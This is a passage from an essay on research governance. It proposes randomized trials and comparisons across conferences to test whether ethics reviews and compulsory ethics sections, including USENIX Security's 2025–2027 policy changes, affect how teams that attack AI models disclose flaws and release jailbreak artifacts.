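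Human reviewers' comments may have more influence, since authors want their papers accepted. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) studies the effects of ethics flags across resubmissions. Successive versions of a paper can show that a team removed a dataset or withdrew its prompts. But authors revise rejected papers anyway, so flagged papers need to be compared with similar papers that nobody flagged.

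Inconsistency among reviewers could help show whether ethics flags change what researchers do. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees that read the same papers mostly flagged different ones. If a flag depends that much on who reads the paper, a study could compare papers on the same topic that went to reviewers who flag often with those that went to reviewers who rarely do. Conferences already have the records for this.

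### A test that could show cause

Random assignment would give a clearer answer. Suppose that several conferences and funders recruited 300 research groups planning to attack AI models, and divided them by lot into three sets of 100:

- **The comparison groups** would follow the existing rules.
- **The prompted groups** would answer the four short questions that Hantke and colleagues propose, on stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed. They would do so when they began a project and again before they released anything.
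- **The reviewed groups** would discuss their plans with a panel before starting, and could get advice within days if they found something dangerous.

Random assignment would spread the conscientious groups, the experienced supervisors and the open-weight targets roughly evenly among the three sets, so a large difference between the sets would probably be due to the prompts or the review. The organisers should assign whole research groups, not individual papers, because students in the same laboratory would share the questions.

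The length and quality of ethics sections should not be the main outcome, since the prompts would almost certainly improve them. These would be better:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Warning the developer | The date of the first report, confirmed by the developer or a coordinator such as CERT/CC |
| Released artifacts | Raters who don't know a group's assignment grade how much work the files leave for an attacker |
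| Testing on live services | The number of queries in the group's logs |
| Abandoned projects | Follow-up of every group for two years, whether or not it publishes |

Withholding more is not always better, so the raters would also need to judge whether the release suited the risk.

A trial with 300 groups could detect only a large effect. If 40% of the comparison groups warned the developer in time and the review raised this to 60%, a trial with about 100 groups in each set would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 in each. These rates are invented because nobody knows what share of teams with a flaw to report do so, and a trial would be worth running partly to find out.

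The researchers would be human subjects in the trial, so a university board would have to review it. The board would probably ask whether leaving the comparison groups without help could endanger the public. Those groups would get the same guidance everyone gets today, and the organisers could agree to intervene if they learned of a dangerous attack that nobody had reported. They would have to count that case as a failure to disclose, even if their intervention led to a report.

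Volunteers might behave better than usual because they knew someone was watching. A conference could reduce this problem with a simpler trial built into its submission form. The form would ask a random half of authors submitting attack papers two extra questions, about whom they had warned and why their release was safe. The conference would then compare what the two halves published. The studies would already be finished, so this trial could test only the effect on disclosure and release. The questions would take little effort to add, and a conference with too few attack papers could repeat the trial over several years.

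### Whether the USENIX changes can serve as an experiment

USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025 and 2026 and voluntary for 2027, which resembles an experiment. Sri Ramulu and colleagues checked the 2024 papers by hand and found that 28% of those at USENIX mentioned disclosing a flaw. Another team could apply the same method to the later years, using the 2024 figure as a baseline.

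A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because much else changed at the same time. USENIX also changed its deadlines and its rules on sharing artifacts, and developers opened new channels for reporting jailbreaks between 2024 and 2026. Disclosure could have risen because it became easier, even if requiring ethics statements had no effect.

Comparing USENIX with other conferences would remove some of these influences. Suppose IEEE S&P kept the ethics section it required for 2026. If disclosure then fell at USENIX in 2027 but held steady at IEEE S&P, USENIX's voluntary rule would be a likelier explanation than a change across the field. CCS would be a poor comparison because it follows USENIX's ethics policy. Many authors also submit to more than one of these conferences and may carry habits between them.

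Disclosure is also difficult to count once the ethics section becomes voluntary, because authors usually mention there that they warned the developer. If they leave the section out, fewer papers could mention disclosure even though just as many teams warned someone. Anyone comparing disclosure before and after the change would need to ask the authors or get the dates of reports from developers.

Released artifacts would be a better outcome to measure, because anyone can inspect them without relying on what authors wrote about ethics. Researchers could grade the files from attack papers each year and check whether teams published more working prompts after 2026. They would have to account for the new rule that lets authors show material to reviewers without making it public, which might reduce releases while the voluntary ethics section increased them.

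USENIX could test much more reliably whether ethics sections change what researchers do by requiring the sections in a random half of the attack papers at its next conference. Both groups of authors would face the same deadlines, developers and reviewers, so only the ethics requirement would differ.
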